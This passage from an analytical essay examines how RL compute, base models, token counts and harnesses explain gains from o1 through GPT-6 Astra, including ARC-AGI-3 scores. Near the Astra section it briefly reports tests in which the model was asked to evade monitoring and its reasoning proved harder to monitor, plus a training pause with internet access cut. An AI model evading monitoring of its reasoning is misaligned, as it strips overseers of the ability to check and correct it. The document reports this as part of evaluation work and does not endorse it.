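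The second comparison, between o3 and GPT-5, can't confirm the rule. Ord reports that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, and writes that this "would fit the expected pattern" of another tenfold increase in RL compute. Someone who already accepts the rule would infer that increase from the threefold gap, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so the inference can't be checked.

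The problem is easier to see as an equation. Let k be how many times more tokens the older model needs, r the increase in RL compute, and m the contribution of everything else in the network, including the base model and better training methods. With Ord's slope,

k = √r × m.

For GPT-5, k is 3, but r and m are unknown. A tenfold increase in RL compute fits if m is about 1, a threefold increase fits if m is 1.7, and no increase fits if m is 3. For o1 and o3, r is about 10, but an observer would need to know m to test whether the square-root relationship holds.

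The comparison is more useful for showing the combined gain from the base model and the reasoning training, because it holds the amount of thinking roughly fixed. On the o1 chart's thinking slope, using a third as many tokens is equivalent to gaining about 14 points on AIME at the same length. This substantial improvement can't come from longer thinking, but a lower price per token would reduce it, for the reason given above.

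### The base models of o3 and GPT-5

The rule assumes m is 1, meaning that nothing important changed apart from RL compute. Ord's method overstates the return to reinforcement learning if o3 had a better base model than o1, and understates it if o3 had a weaker one, perhaps because OpenAI chose a smaller network to save money.

A difference in base model between o1 and o3 could change the rule greatly in either direction. If the threefold gap between them is exact and a better base contributed a factor of 1.5, reinforcement learning contributed only a factor of 2, and matching 100x more thinking takes about 4 million times the RL compute. If a weaker base instead reduced the gap by a factor of 1.5, reinforcement learning contributed a factor of 4.5, and about 1,200 times the RL compute is enough. The o3 training chart is somewhat reassuring, because Ord can draw one slope through both models'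 points, and a much better base should have produced a jump where o3's points begin. But a modest jump would be hard to see with so few points, near the top of the scale.

The best evidence from OpenAI itself about which models share a base is their knowledge cutoffs. Its documentation gives October 2023 for both GPT-4o and o1, and June 2024 for both o3 and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model released the same week as o3. The matching dates support the assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and Ho and Berg's suggestion that OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1, in which case the base changed between o1 and o3. Both pairings are inferences, though, and neither is certain, because two different networks can have the same cutoff.

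OpenAI lists a knowledge cutoff at the end of September 2024 for GPT-5, which could reflect either a new pre-training run or mid-training. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, reported in late 2025 that OpenAI hadn't completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published the training records that would confirm this. Even if the report is right, mid-training or a smaller pre-training run could account for the later cutoffs, so o1, o3 and GPT-5 may have started their reasoning training from different networks.

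The estimates of training compute are inferences too. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, a very large model from February 2025. On this account, OpenAI chose a smaller network and focused on post-training because it was under pressure to release a model soon and lacked the time, data and experimental compute to do the same with a network as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and says that the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

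If the estimate is right, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which is good evidence that a larger pre-training run did not produce its lead on tasks such as coding. GPT-5 may still have had better pre-training data, and it had more time to think, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for the whole lead.

It also has little bearing on Ord's comparison, which is between GPT-5 and o3, not GPT-4.5. GPT-5's base model could be smaller than GPT-4.5's and still be larger or better than o3's. Epoch AI offers only a loose limit on o3's training compute, which it puts at less than three times that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. So the growth in compute up to o3 was modest by the standards of earlier generations. Pre-training also improves through better data and methods, which a compute estimate doesn't capture.

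Epoch AI and Ord disagree sharply about how much post-training helps. Epoch AI writes that, with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It gives a rough example in which spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

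Ord gets a much lower value by combining two conversions. Two earlier analyses, one of them based on board games, estimate that 100x more training improves performance about as much as 1,000x more thinking. By Ord's own rule, matching the gain from 1,000x more thinking takes 1,000,000x more reinforcement learning. Together, these conversions imply that tripling RL compute is equivalent to only a 1.4-fold increase in pre-training (the cube root of 3).

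The two estimates may differ partly because they count different things. If Epoch AI's estimate includes the longer thinking that reasoning training makes possible, it credits training with gains that Ord attributes separately to longer thinking, which users pay for. Ord's figure assumes that a result from board games also holds for language models. Deciding between the estimates would require comparing two models that differ only in RL compute, and neither estimate is based on such a comparison.

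### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026 Epoch AI published a reply that accepts much of Ord's case. It agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, more thinking often seems more efficient than more RL compute. It advises taking the 10,000x figure "with a grain of salt", for three reasons.

The first is that the data are limited. Ord reads his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and such trends are often sensitive to details that outsiders don't know. The missing numbers are less of a problem than this suggests, given the later version of the o1 chart. The three-point errors above show that the shortage of points is more serious.

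Epoch AI also argues that better methods can change the slope. In a published comparison, at far smaller scale than o1, one reinforcement learning recipe improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as an older one. Doubling the slope on the o1 chart would raise it from 16.5 to 33 points per tenfold increase in compute, slightly more than the 30 points from a tenfold increase in thinking. Ord's gap between 100x and 10,000x would then disappear. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it trained o1 and o3, because it was still a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI thinks that better tasks and training environments have probably raised the returns since.

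Better methods improve the outlook for reinforcement learning, but they also weaken the case for crediting past gains to RL compute. If OpenAI improved its methods between o1 and o3, some of o3's advantage came from those improvements rather than from the tenfold increase in compute, and the return to compute alone was even lower than Ord estimated.

The remaining reason is that developers now use reinforcement learning (RL) for much more than mathematics and coding. Training a model to use a spreadsheet, for example, adds to total RL compute without necessarily raising its AIME score. A curve of AIME scores against total RL compute would then flatten even if every part of the training was working well. o1's chart is therefore a poor guide to GPT-5 and later models, because it dates from a period when RL concentrated on mathematics and code. The return to RL compute is also hard to define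 without naming the tasks.

Ord gave his fullest answers to this kind of criticism before Epoch AI's piece, in the LessWrong discussion. One commenter there argued that reinforcement learning raises the level at which longer thinking stops helping. The commenter said that no amount of extra thinking would bring GPT-4 up to GPT-5, so treating the two kinds of compute as interchangeable misses the main benefit. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer thinking productive and said that most of its benefit comes that way, which requires extra compute with every use.

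The exchange narrows the disagreement a good deal. Ord's rule applies only where both curves are still rising, as they were for o1 on AIME. Below that range, extra thinking may achieve nothing until the model has had more training, in which case no amount of thinking can substitute for that training. The same interaction between R and T appeared when GPT-4o got 64 attempts at each question.

Ord also estimated in that discussion that 20% of the gain would come from reinforcement learning with the number of tokens held fixed. He assumed that a developer who divides its effort well would scale thinking by twice as many orders of magnitude as RL compute. Reinforcement learning would then get half as many tenfold increases and gain half as much from each, for a ratio of 1 to 4. OpenAI described o3 as scaling both by an order of magnitude, for which the same rule gives a ratio of 1 to 2, or about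 33%. Both figures are calculated from the rule rather than measured on a model, and neither includes any gain from a better base model.

### xAI's chart and the room left to grow

How much further developers can increase RL compute depends on how it compares with pre-training compute. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, made an unusual disclosure of both in its July 2025 launch video for Grok 4, which included a bar chart of training compute for recent generations. The bar for Grok 4 appears to be split about equally between pre-training and RL. Ord takes this to mean that xAI had reached the point where further growth in RL would add substantially to the cost of training.

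In his original essay, Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5 for the other leading developers, which he thought were close behind. The preprint allows for 10x or 100x. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, he put the remaining room at about 10x before RL compute equals pre-training compute. He added that companies could afford another 10x after that, because GPT-4.5 had already shown they could pay for a much larger run. He expected no appreciable slowing until 2027.

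xAI's chart supports the claim about cost better than any claim about returns. It has no units, so it shows a ratio and not an amount. It doesn't show what xAI counts as reinforcement learning, which might or might not include failed runs and the experiments needed to choose the training tasks. It also has no test scores, so nobody can read from it what the orange part of the bar added to Grok 4. For that, xAI would have had to publish results from several points during the training, with the number of thinking tokens at each, as OpenAI partly did for o1.

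## GPT-5.5 and its successors: a new base model and fewer tokens

Ord's exchange rate is valid only if OpenAI changed little besides RL compute from one model to the next. That condition fails for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, because the company's president had said that the model would have a new base. OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5.5 got better results than GPT-5.4 with fewer tokens, so longer thinking is unlikely to explain the gain. The main remaining candidates are the base model and the reasoning training.

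### Who said that the base was new

The press described GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* and AI News' *GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's most capable agentic AI model yet* (2026) use nearly the same words, and neither attributes them to OpenAI.

The most direct source is an interview from before the launch, Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Kantrowitz asked about a forthcoming model codenamed Spud, which became GPT-5.5. "I think of Spud as a new base, as a new pretrain," Brockman answered, adding that it contained perhaps two years of research. He then described the reinforcement learning that OpenAI does on top of a base model.

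OpenAI did say that the base was new, but Brockman's answer doesn't support the rest of the press description, that no model between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had a new base. There is some reason to doubt that claim. The knowledge cutoff moved from September 2024 in GPT-5.1 to August 2025 in GPT-5.2, although mid-training alone could explain the change. If the claim is wrong, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 may not share one base with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. This matters less for the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where the base changed in any case.

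It is unknown how much the reasoning training changed. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) does not give the amount of compute used for either stage.

GPT-5.5 may even have had less reasoning training than GPT-5.4. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the first release would be an early version and that OpenAI would then do much more of each step. A developer that makes frequent releases has a reason to ship a new base as soon as it beats the old model, and to add reinforcement learning later. If GPT-5.5 did have less reasoning training, the new base contributed more than the whole gain. For example, if a score rose by 5 points even though the lighter reasoning training lowered it by 3, the new base raised it by 8.

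### The scores

The Next Web reports that GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software. It scored 84.9% on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests operating a computer. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 on all four and used fewer tokens. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* quotes Brockman describing it to reporters as a "faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens".

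OpenAI's system card has a more careful comparison for health questions. HealthBench gives an answer points for each item it covers on a list, so a longer answer can score higher without being more useful. OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much length alone adds to a score, then adjusted every score to a standard length of 2,000 characters.

| Length-adjusted score | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change from GPT-5.4 |
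|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.7 | 54.0 | 56.5 | +2.5 |
| HealthBench Hard | 34.7 | 29.1 | 31.5 | +2.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | −0.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.2 | 48.1 | 51.8 | +3.7 |

On HealthBench Professional, the raw score rose by 5.3 points, from 51.9 to 57.2, while the average answer grew from 3,308 to 3,818 characters. At OpenAI's rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters, the extra length accounts for about 1.5 of the 5.3 points. OpenAI's correction for length is a rare case of a developer removing a confound from its own result. But it covers only the answer the user reads, and the hidden thinking may also have changed in length.

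GPT-5, from August 2025, still beats GPT-5.5 on two of the four tests, so a new base model doesn't guarantee a higher score on every test. For the older models in such tables, OpenAI tests the latest versions, which can score differently from the versions it launched.

### What a gain with fewer tokens rules out

If a new model scores higher than the old one while writing fewer tokens, something other than longer thinking must have changed, such as the base model, the reasoning training or the harness. This argument doesn't require knowing how OpenAI trained the model, but it does require accurate token counts.

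The published gain is then a lower limit on what the other changes achieved. Let T₀ be the number of tokens that GPT-5.4 uses and T₁ the smaller number that GPT-5.5 uses, and keep the harness fixed. If more thinking still helps the new model, then

f(B₁, R₁, T₀, H) − f(B₀, R₀, T₀, H) ≥ f(B₁, R₁, T₁, H) − f(B₀, R₀, T₀, H).

The left side is the matched-token comparison and the right side is the published gain, so GPT-5.5 would look at least as good in a matched-token test as it does in the launch figures.

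A drop in average token use is somewhat weaker evidence against longer thinking as the cause of a gain, because the average can fall while the model thinks longer on hard tasks. For example, on a test with 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, the old model might use 10,000 tokens on each easy task and 50,000 on each hard one, while the new model uses 4,000 and 60,000. Average use falls from 18,000 tokens to 15,200, yet the new model thinks 20% longer on the hard tasks, where it has the most room to improve. Longer thinking could then account for much of the gain. It still wouldn't be the only change, since the new model must also have learned to use fewer tokens on the easy tasks. Token counts for each task would show whether the new model thinks longer on the hard ones.

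The harness is another possible cause. OpenAI claimed the token savings for tasks in Codex, its coding product, and Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company was merging several slightly different harnesses into one. A better harness can both raise scores and save tokens, for example by giving the model the right file at the start. A fair comparison requires running both models in the same version of Codex.

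If the harness is held fixed, the gain comes from the base model, the reasoning training or both. Either can save tokens. A better base may recall a theorem the old one had to derive. Better reasoning training may teach the model to drop a failing approach sooner, or the developer may reward short correct answers more than long ones. In both cases, the customer gets a better answer with fewer tokens.

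The base model also affects how much reasoning training improves the results. A stronger base solves more practice problems, so reinforcement learning has more successful attempts to learn from. Only OpenAI could measure this effect, by applying each model's reasoning training to the other's base.

AI News puts GPT-5.5's price per token at twice the old one, but The Next Web reports OpenAI's claim that most workflows cost less in total. If every price doubles, a task gets cheaper only when the model uses less than half as many tokens. OpenAI's claim therefore implies a much larger saving than "fewer tokens" does, unless OpenAI also counts what customers save by not having to repeat failed attempts.

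### What the token count leaves out

A token count measures how much text a model wrote, which indicates only roughly how much work went into an answer. OpenAI hides the reasoning text, so outsiders can't check how closely the two match.

Parallel attempts can make a reported token count misleading. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel computation. If a model makes ten simultaneous attempts of 5,000 tokens each, it generates 50,000 tokens in total. If the developer reports only the attempt it returns, the count is a tenth of that total. If it reports all ten, the total is right, but readers can't distinguish it from a single chain of 50,000 tokens, which is a very different way of using them. GPT-4o gained little from 64 separate attempts at each exam question, while o1's long chains came with a large improvement.

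Estimating the length of a model's reasoning from the summary shown to users gives too low a figure. The billed token count corrects this, but it can't show whether a new model used fewer tokens because it found a shorter solution or because it checked its work less.

Models may also use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can fit the same text into fewer tokens. If a new tokenizer puts 25% more text into each token, a chain of thought that used to take 10,000 tokens takes 8,000 with the same wording. Outsiders can check for this by sending the same long document to both models and comparing the number of input tokens billed.

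Tools let a model move work out of its own text. To find a number with some property, a model can test candidates one by one in its chain of thought, or it can write a ten-line program that tests a million of them. The program takes perhaps a hundred output tokens, and its result comes back as input. A model that learned during training when to write such programs will look more concise because an ordinary processor now does part of the work.

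The most important omission is the computation behind each token. A common approximation is

computation for an answer ≈ 2 × N × T,

where N is the number of parameters that the network uses for each token and T is the number of tokens. A network with twice the N that writes half as many tokens does the same amount of computation. GPT-5.5's higher price is at most a weak sign of a larger network.

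GPT-5.5's speed doesn't show whether its network is larger than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI says the two models produce each token equally fast, but AI News describes GPT-5.5 as co-designed with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, and better hardware can run a larger network at the same speed.

There is some general evidence that models are doing more of their reasoning inside the network and less in text. In a note to its reply to Ord, Epoch AI says that models' ability to reason in a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token, appears to be growing exponentially. It says reinforcement learning doesn't seem to drive this trend, which may depend on larger models. If that holds for GPT-5.5, the new base model is partly responsible for the shorter chains of thought. A gain with fewer tokens then can't come solely from longer written thinking, but it could still come from more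 computation per answer.

### Forty-three million tokens or five million

A higher price per token can also offset much of the saving from using fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%, and GPT-5.2 matched that score with 5 million. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but Epoch AI puts the fall in cost at only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

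Epoch AI holds the score fixed here and lets the tokens vary, the reverse of a matched-token comparison. This avoids arguments about whether a point near the top of a test is worth as much as a point in the middle. But it doesn't control for the models' size or training. OpenAI sold o4-mini as a small model, and Epoch AI ran it at high effort against GPT-5.2, a more expensive model, at low effort. A small model generating many tokens may use about as much computation as a large model generating few, so the 8.6-fold reduction in tokens overstates the reduction in computation.

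A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold per year, at the low end of the five- to tenfold yearly fall that Epoch AI estimates for reaching any fixed level of capability. Epoch attributes that trend to several causes, including smaller models that imitate larger ones, more concise reasoning, more efficient software for running models, and cheaper hardware. The FrontierMath saving came months before GPT-5.5, so large token savings don't require GPT-5.5's base, though they may have required GPT-5.2's if that was also new.

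### GPT-6 Astra and the 100,000 GPUs

OpenAI said less about the base model of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026. In the launch post, OpenAI credits the model to bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed to the gain. When asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* whether Astra was a new pre-train, Brockman replied that OpenAI wasn't discussing internal details. He did say that it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

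Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* adds that this was OpenAI's largest training run so far, at its Stargate site in Texas. A number of chips is not an amount of compute, which also depends on the speed of the chips, how busy they are and how long the run lasts:

training compute = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

All else equal, a four-month run takes four times the compute of a one-month run on the same chips. OpenAI's figure also doesn't separate pre-training from reinforcement learning, which can fill a data centre too because the model has to generate its practice attempts. Brockman told Stratechery that a lot of the compute went into safety and alignment. The statement that it was the largest run is good evidence that OpenAI used more compute for training in total, but it doesn't show which stage got the increase.

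OpenAI also said that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. "Supervising" could mean several things. If older models monitored training for hardware faults and crashed jobs, they saved engineers' time but had little effect on what Astra learned. If they graded Astra's answers, they directly affected its reasoning training and could have extended it to tasks that a simple program can't grade. In that case, some of Astra's gain comes from the abilities of earlier models, and even a complete record of Astra's own training compute would omit the compute used to train its graders.

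The scores in OpenAI's launch post rose very unevenly from GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| ExploitGym (exploiting software flaws) | 30.3 | 42.4 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6 | 96.0 |
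| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9 | 60.3 |

The pattern of gains in the table is at best weak evidence that targeted training caused much of the improvement. A better base might help a little on every task, while extra reinforcement learning might help most on the kinds of task it covered. The table fits the second pattern better, and OpenAI says that it trained Astra specifically for professional environments. But GPQA Diamond scores have almost no room left to rise, and a better base could also produce sudden jumps on long tasks, where one early mistake spoils everything after it.

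The table also doesn't control for the amount of thinking, because OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort level. ExploitGym is more informative than the other rows because OpenAI says Astra used substantially fewer output tokens there. As with GPT-5.5, longer written thinking therefore can't fully explain the 12-point gain.

Some of the other claims involve harness changes. OpenAI updated Codex alongside Astra, and the 1.9 times speedup it reported on Mind2Web, a test of web tasks, reflects both the new model and the new software. OpenAI used its own harness for ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 99.9%.

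OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. It attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps, which fits the idea that more of the work now happens inside the network. Axios reports that Pachocki told reporters one remedy would be to make models write out more of their reasoning. If OpenAI does this, token counts could rise in a later generation for reasons unrelated to how much thinking the tasks need.

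### GPT-6.2 and the falling price of a task

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had scrapped the version in between, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. A completely new pre-training run on Astra's scale seems unlikely in 75 days, but OpenAI could have started one before September. If GPT-6.2 Astra shares GPT-6 Astra's base model, comparing the two would show the effect of further training much better than the step to GPT-5.5 does.

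OpenAI again promises better results with fewer output tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The most useful figure comes from GDPval v2, an internal test of professional tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor with 22% fewer output tokens. That figure measures token use directly, while many of the other efficiency claims are about cost, which is harder to interpret because OpenAI cut its prices at the same time.

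Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) has the figures needed to separate the effect of lower prices from that of lower token use. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured a cost of $4.00 per task for GPT-6.2 Astra, 36% less than the $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had cut its input and output prices by 20%, which alone would lower the cost to $4.99. Lower token use can explain at most the remaining 20% drop, from $4.99 to $4.00, if Artificial Analysis used list prices. Cached input, which is text the model has already processed and reads again, became 60% cheaper, so price cuts account for more of the saving on tasks that rely on it more.

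The uncertainty is larger for long tasks, in which a model rereads its history many times. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI reports a gain of 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost. The model must have used at least 58% fewer tokens if cached input made up none of the bill, but a 17% reduction would be enough if it made up the whole bill.

A model can also save tokens by stopping early. In a review that thezvi quotes, the company Every, which tried GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, found that the model stopped too soon when asked to build a complete program. Stopping early usually lowers a benchmark score, so OpenAI's higher scores are evidence against early stopping as the general explanation for the token savings. Everyday work isn't scored, however, and a low token count there may partly reflect work that the user still has to do.

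## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra was released with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. The two scores come from different harnesses, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better the new model is. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, gives Astra's scores in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. All twelve scores come from one network, so the base model and the reasoning training are fixed, and only the reasoning effort and the harness vary.

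### The games and the score

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to learn by trying things. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed it.

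ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "Semi-Private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The official scores come from the Semi-Private set. Outside researchers can use only the public games, which have 183 levels in total, as *Schema* (2026) notes.

The score measures how few actions a model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. If h is the human baseline for a level (slightly better than the median of the people who completed it) and a is the number of actions the model took, the score for that level is

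S = min(1.15, h / a)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize stops a run at about five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, with the fifth level of a game worth five times as much as the first. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the benchmark score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking and running code don't count against the score.

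The percentage score depends on both how many games a model completes and how many actions it takes, so it is not the share of games solved or a probability of success. A model could score 50% by completing half the games at the human pace, or by completing all of them with 1.4 times as many actions. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so 100% is not a typical human score.

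### What each harness keeps between moves

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. After each move, the model receives the new grid and its own earlier replies, including any notes it wrote in them. It doesn't receive its earlier hidden reasoning, so any reasoning it needs later must be in those replies. Once the history passes 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest messages, along with any notes in them.

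The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer built for its model. For Astra, the harness passes the hidden reasoning back to the model with each request and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the start.

ARC Prize changed the Standard harness's instructions when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%. The new instructions invite the model to carry notes forward. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says ARC Prize wouldn't retest the six earlier models because that would cost about $40,000. Those six probably include GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Some of the rise from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to Sol's 7.8% may be due to the new instructions. ARC Prize tested both Sol and Astra after the change, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

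### OpenAI's experiment with Sol

OpenAI suspected that the harness was lowering Sol's score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report running Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction turned on. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

The experiment holds the base model and the reasoning training fixed, so the 25 points come from the harness. But changing the harness also changed the amount of thinking, T, even though both runs used maximum effort. In the official harness, Sol had to work out the game again before every move. With its earlier reasoning available, it thought less each time and played more coherently. Since the score rose while the output fell, longer thinking can't explain the gain.

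OpenAI gives no score for retained reasoning without compaction, so its experiment can't show how much of Sol's gain came from retaining its earlier reasoning and how much came from retaining a record of its old moves.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the Semi-Private ones. Sol's official score was much higher on the public set (13.3%) than on the Semi-Private set (7.8%), so OpenAI's experiment doesn't show that Sol beats Opus 5 on the same games.

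### 99.9% against 7.8%

ARC Prize ran Astra on the Semi-Private games in September, with these results:

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
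| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Sol's 7.8% comes from the Standard harness at maximum effort, so the matching score for Astra is 62.7%. The Next Web (TNW) was among the outlets that had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW admitted the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison.

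That is still a gain of 55 points, and Astra doesn't seem to have achieved it by using more tokens. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says Sol's run cost nearly $20,000. OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token for Astra, so at Sol's prices Astra's run would have cost about $10,400. If the mix of input and output was similar, Astra used roughly half as many tokens as Sol. Since the harness was the same and Astra used fewer tokens, most of the gain must come from the base model and the reasoning training together.

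Some of the 55 points may be specific to this test. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote unusually precise and dense notes, using a shorthand it made up for each game to record positions, rules and planned moves. Better notes help a lot in a harness where notes are the only memory, but probably less in one where the model keeps its reasoning. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar puzzles, since the games had been public for more than five months when Astra came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, whose improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. Neither case proves that the developer targeted the benchmark.

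A full comparison of the two models needs four scores, and one of them is missing:

| Semi-Private games, maximum effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize's post on Astra gives no Provider Adapter score for Sol, and OpenAI tested Sol with similar settings only on the public games. There, the better harness added 25 points to Sol's score, multiplying it by 2.9. If it adds as many points on the Semi-Private games, Sol would score about 33%. If it multiplies the score by the same factor, Sol would score about 22%. By these rough estimates, Astra would lead Sol by 66 to 76 points in the Provider Adapter harness, compared with 55 in the Standard one. The size of the generational gain would then depend on which harness both models used.

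### How the order of the changes decides the credit

Astra's own results are complete enough to show an interaction in numbers. Take the step from effort "none" in the Standard harness (35.2%) to maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness (98.6%). The total gain is 63.4 points, and there are two ways to get there:

effort first: (62.7 − 35.2) + (98.6 − 62.7) = 27.5 + 35.9

harness first: (96.7 − 35.2) + (98.6 − 96.7) = 61.5 + 1.9

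The share of the gain attributed to effort depends on whether the analyst changes the effort or the harness first. Raising effort first adds 27.5 points, or 43% of the total gain, while raising it after switching to the better harness adds only 1.9 points, or 3%. Both calculations are correct and use the same four scores. Averaging them attributes 23% of the gain to effort, but that figure doesn't describe the effect of raising effort under either harness.

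A plausible reason that higher effort helps less in the better harness is that the harness keeps Astra's reasoning between moves, so the model has less to work out. When the harness deletes the reasoning after every move, a high effort setting gives the model more time to work out the game again. Thinking and memory can partly replace each other here, so keeping the reasoning makes long thinking less valuable, whereas reasoning training made it more valuable.

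The other reason is a ceiling effect. At 96.7%, Astra has only 3.3 points left to gain, so extra effort can't add 27.5 points. More effort still helped in the Provider Adapter harness, where the run at maximum effort cost 26% less than the run at "none". The score also doesn't show how far Astra surpassed the human baseline. In the maximum-effort run, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average, but the cap keeps the score from rising once a model uses about 13% fewer.

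Log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score s, partly correct for this by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, effort gets 23% of the gain if it changes first and 18% if the harness does. The two orders nearly agree, which suggests that the ceiling caused most of the disagreement. But the agreement disappears with a different choice of runs:

| Step, from Standard to Provider Adapter | Effort's share in points: effort first / harness first | Effort's share in log-odds: effort first / harness first |
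|---|---|---|
| "None" to max | 43% / 3% | 23% / 18% |
| "None" to high | 30% / 5% | 11% / 47% |
| Low to max | 56% / 1% | 36% / 6% |

The step from "none" to high reverses the log-odds result because Astra scored 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort. In log-odds, that 1.3-point difference is more than twice as large as the 27.5-point difference between 35.2% and 62.7%. But the set has only 55 games, so each game is worth 1.8 points, and under ARC Prize's testing policy each score comes from a single run. A few wasted moves in one game could therefore determine how much of the gain is attributed to effort.

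There is no particular reason to prefer log-odds here, since they suit probabilities and this score is an average of squared and capped efficiency ratios. The result that holds for every choice in the table is that more effort adds very little to Astra's score, measured in points, once it has the better harness.

### Whether "none" means no thinking

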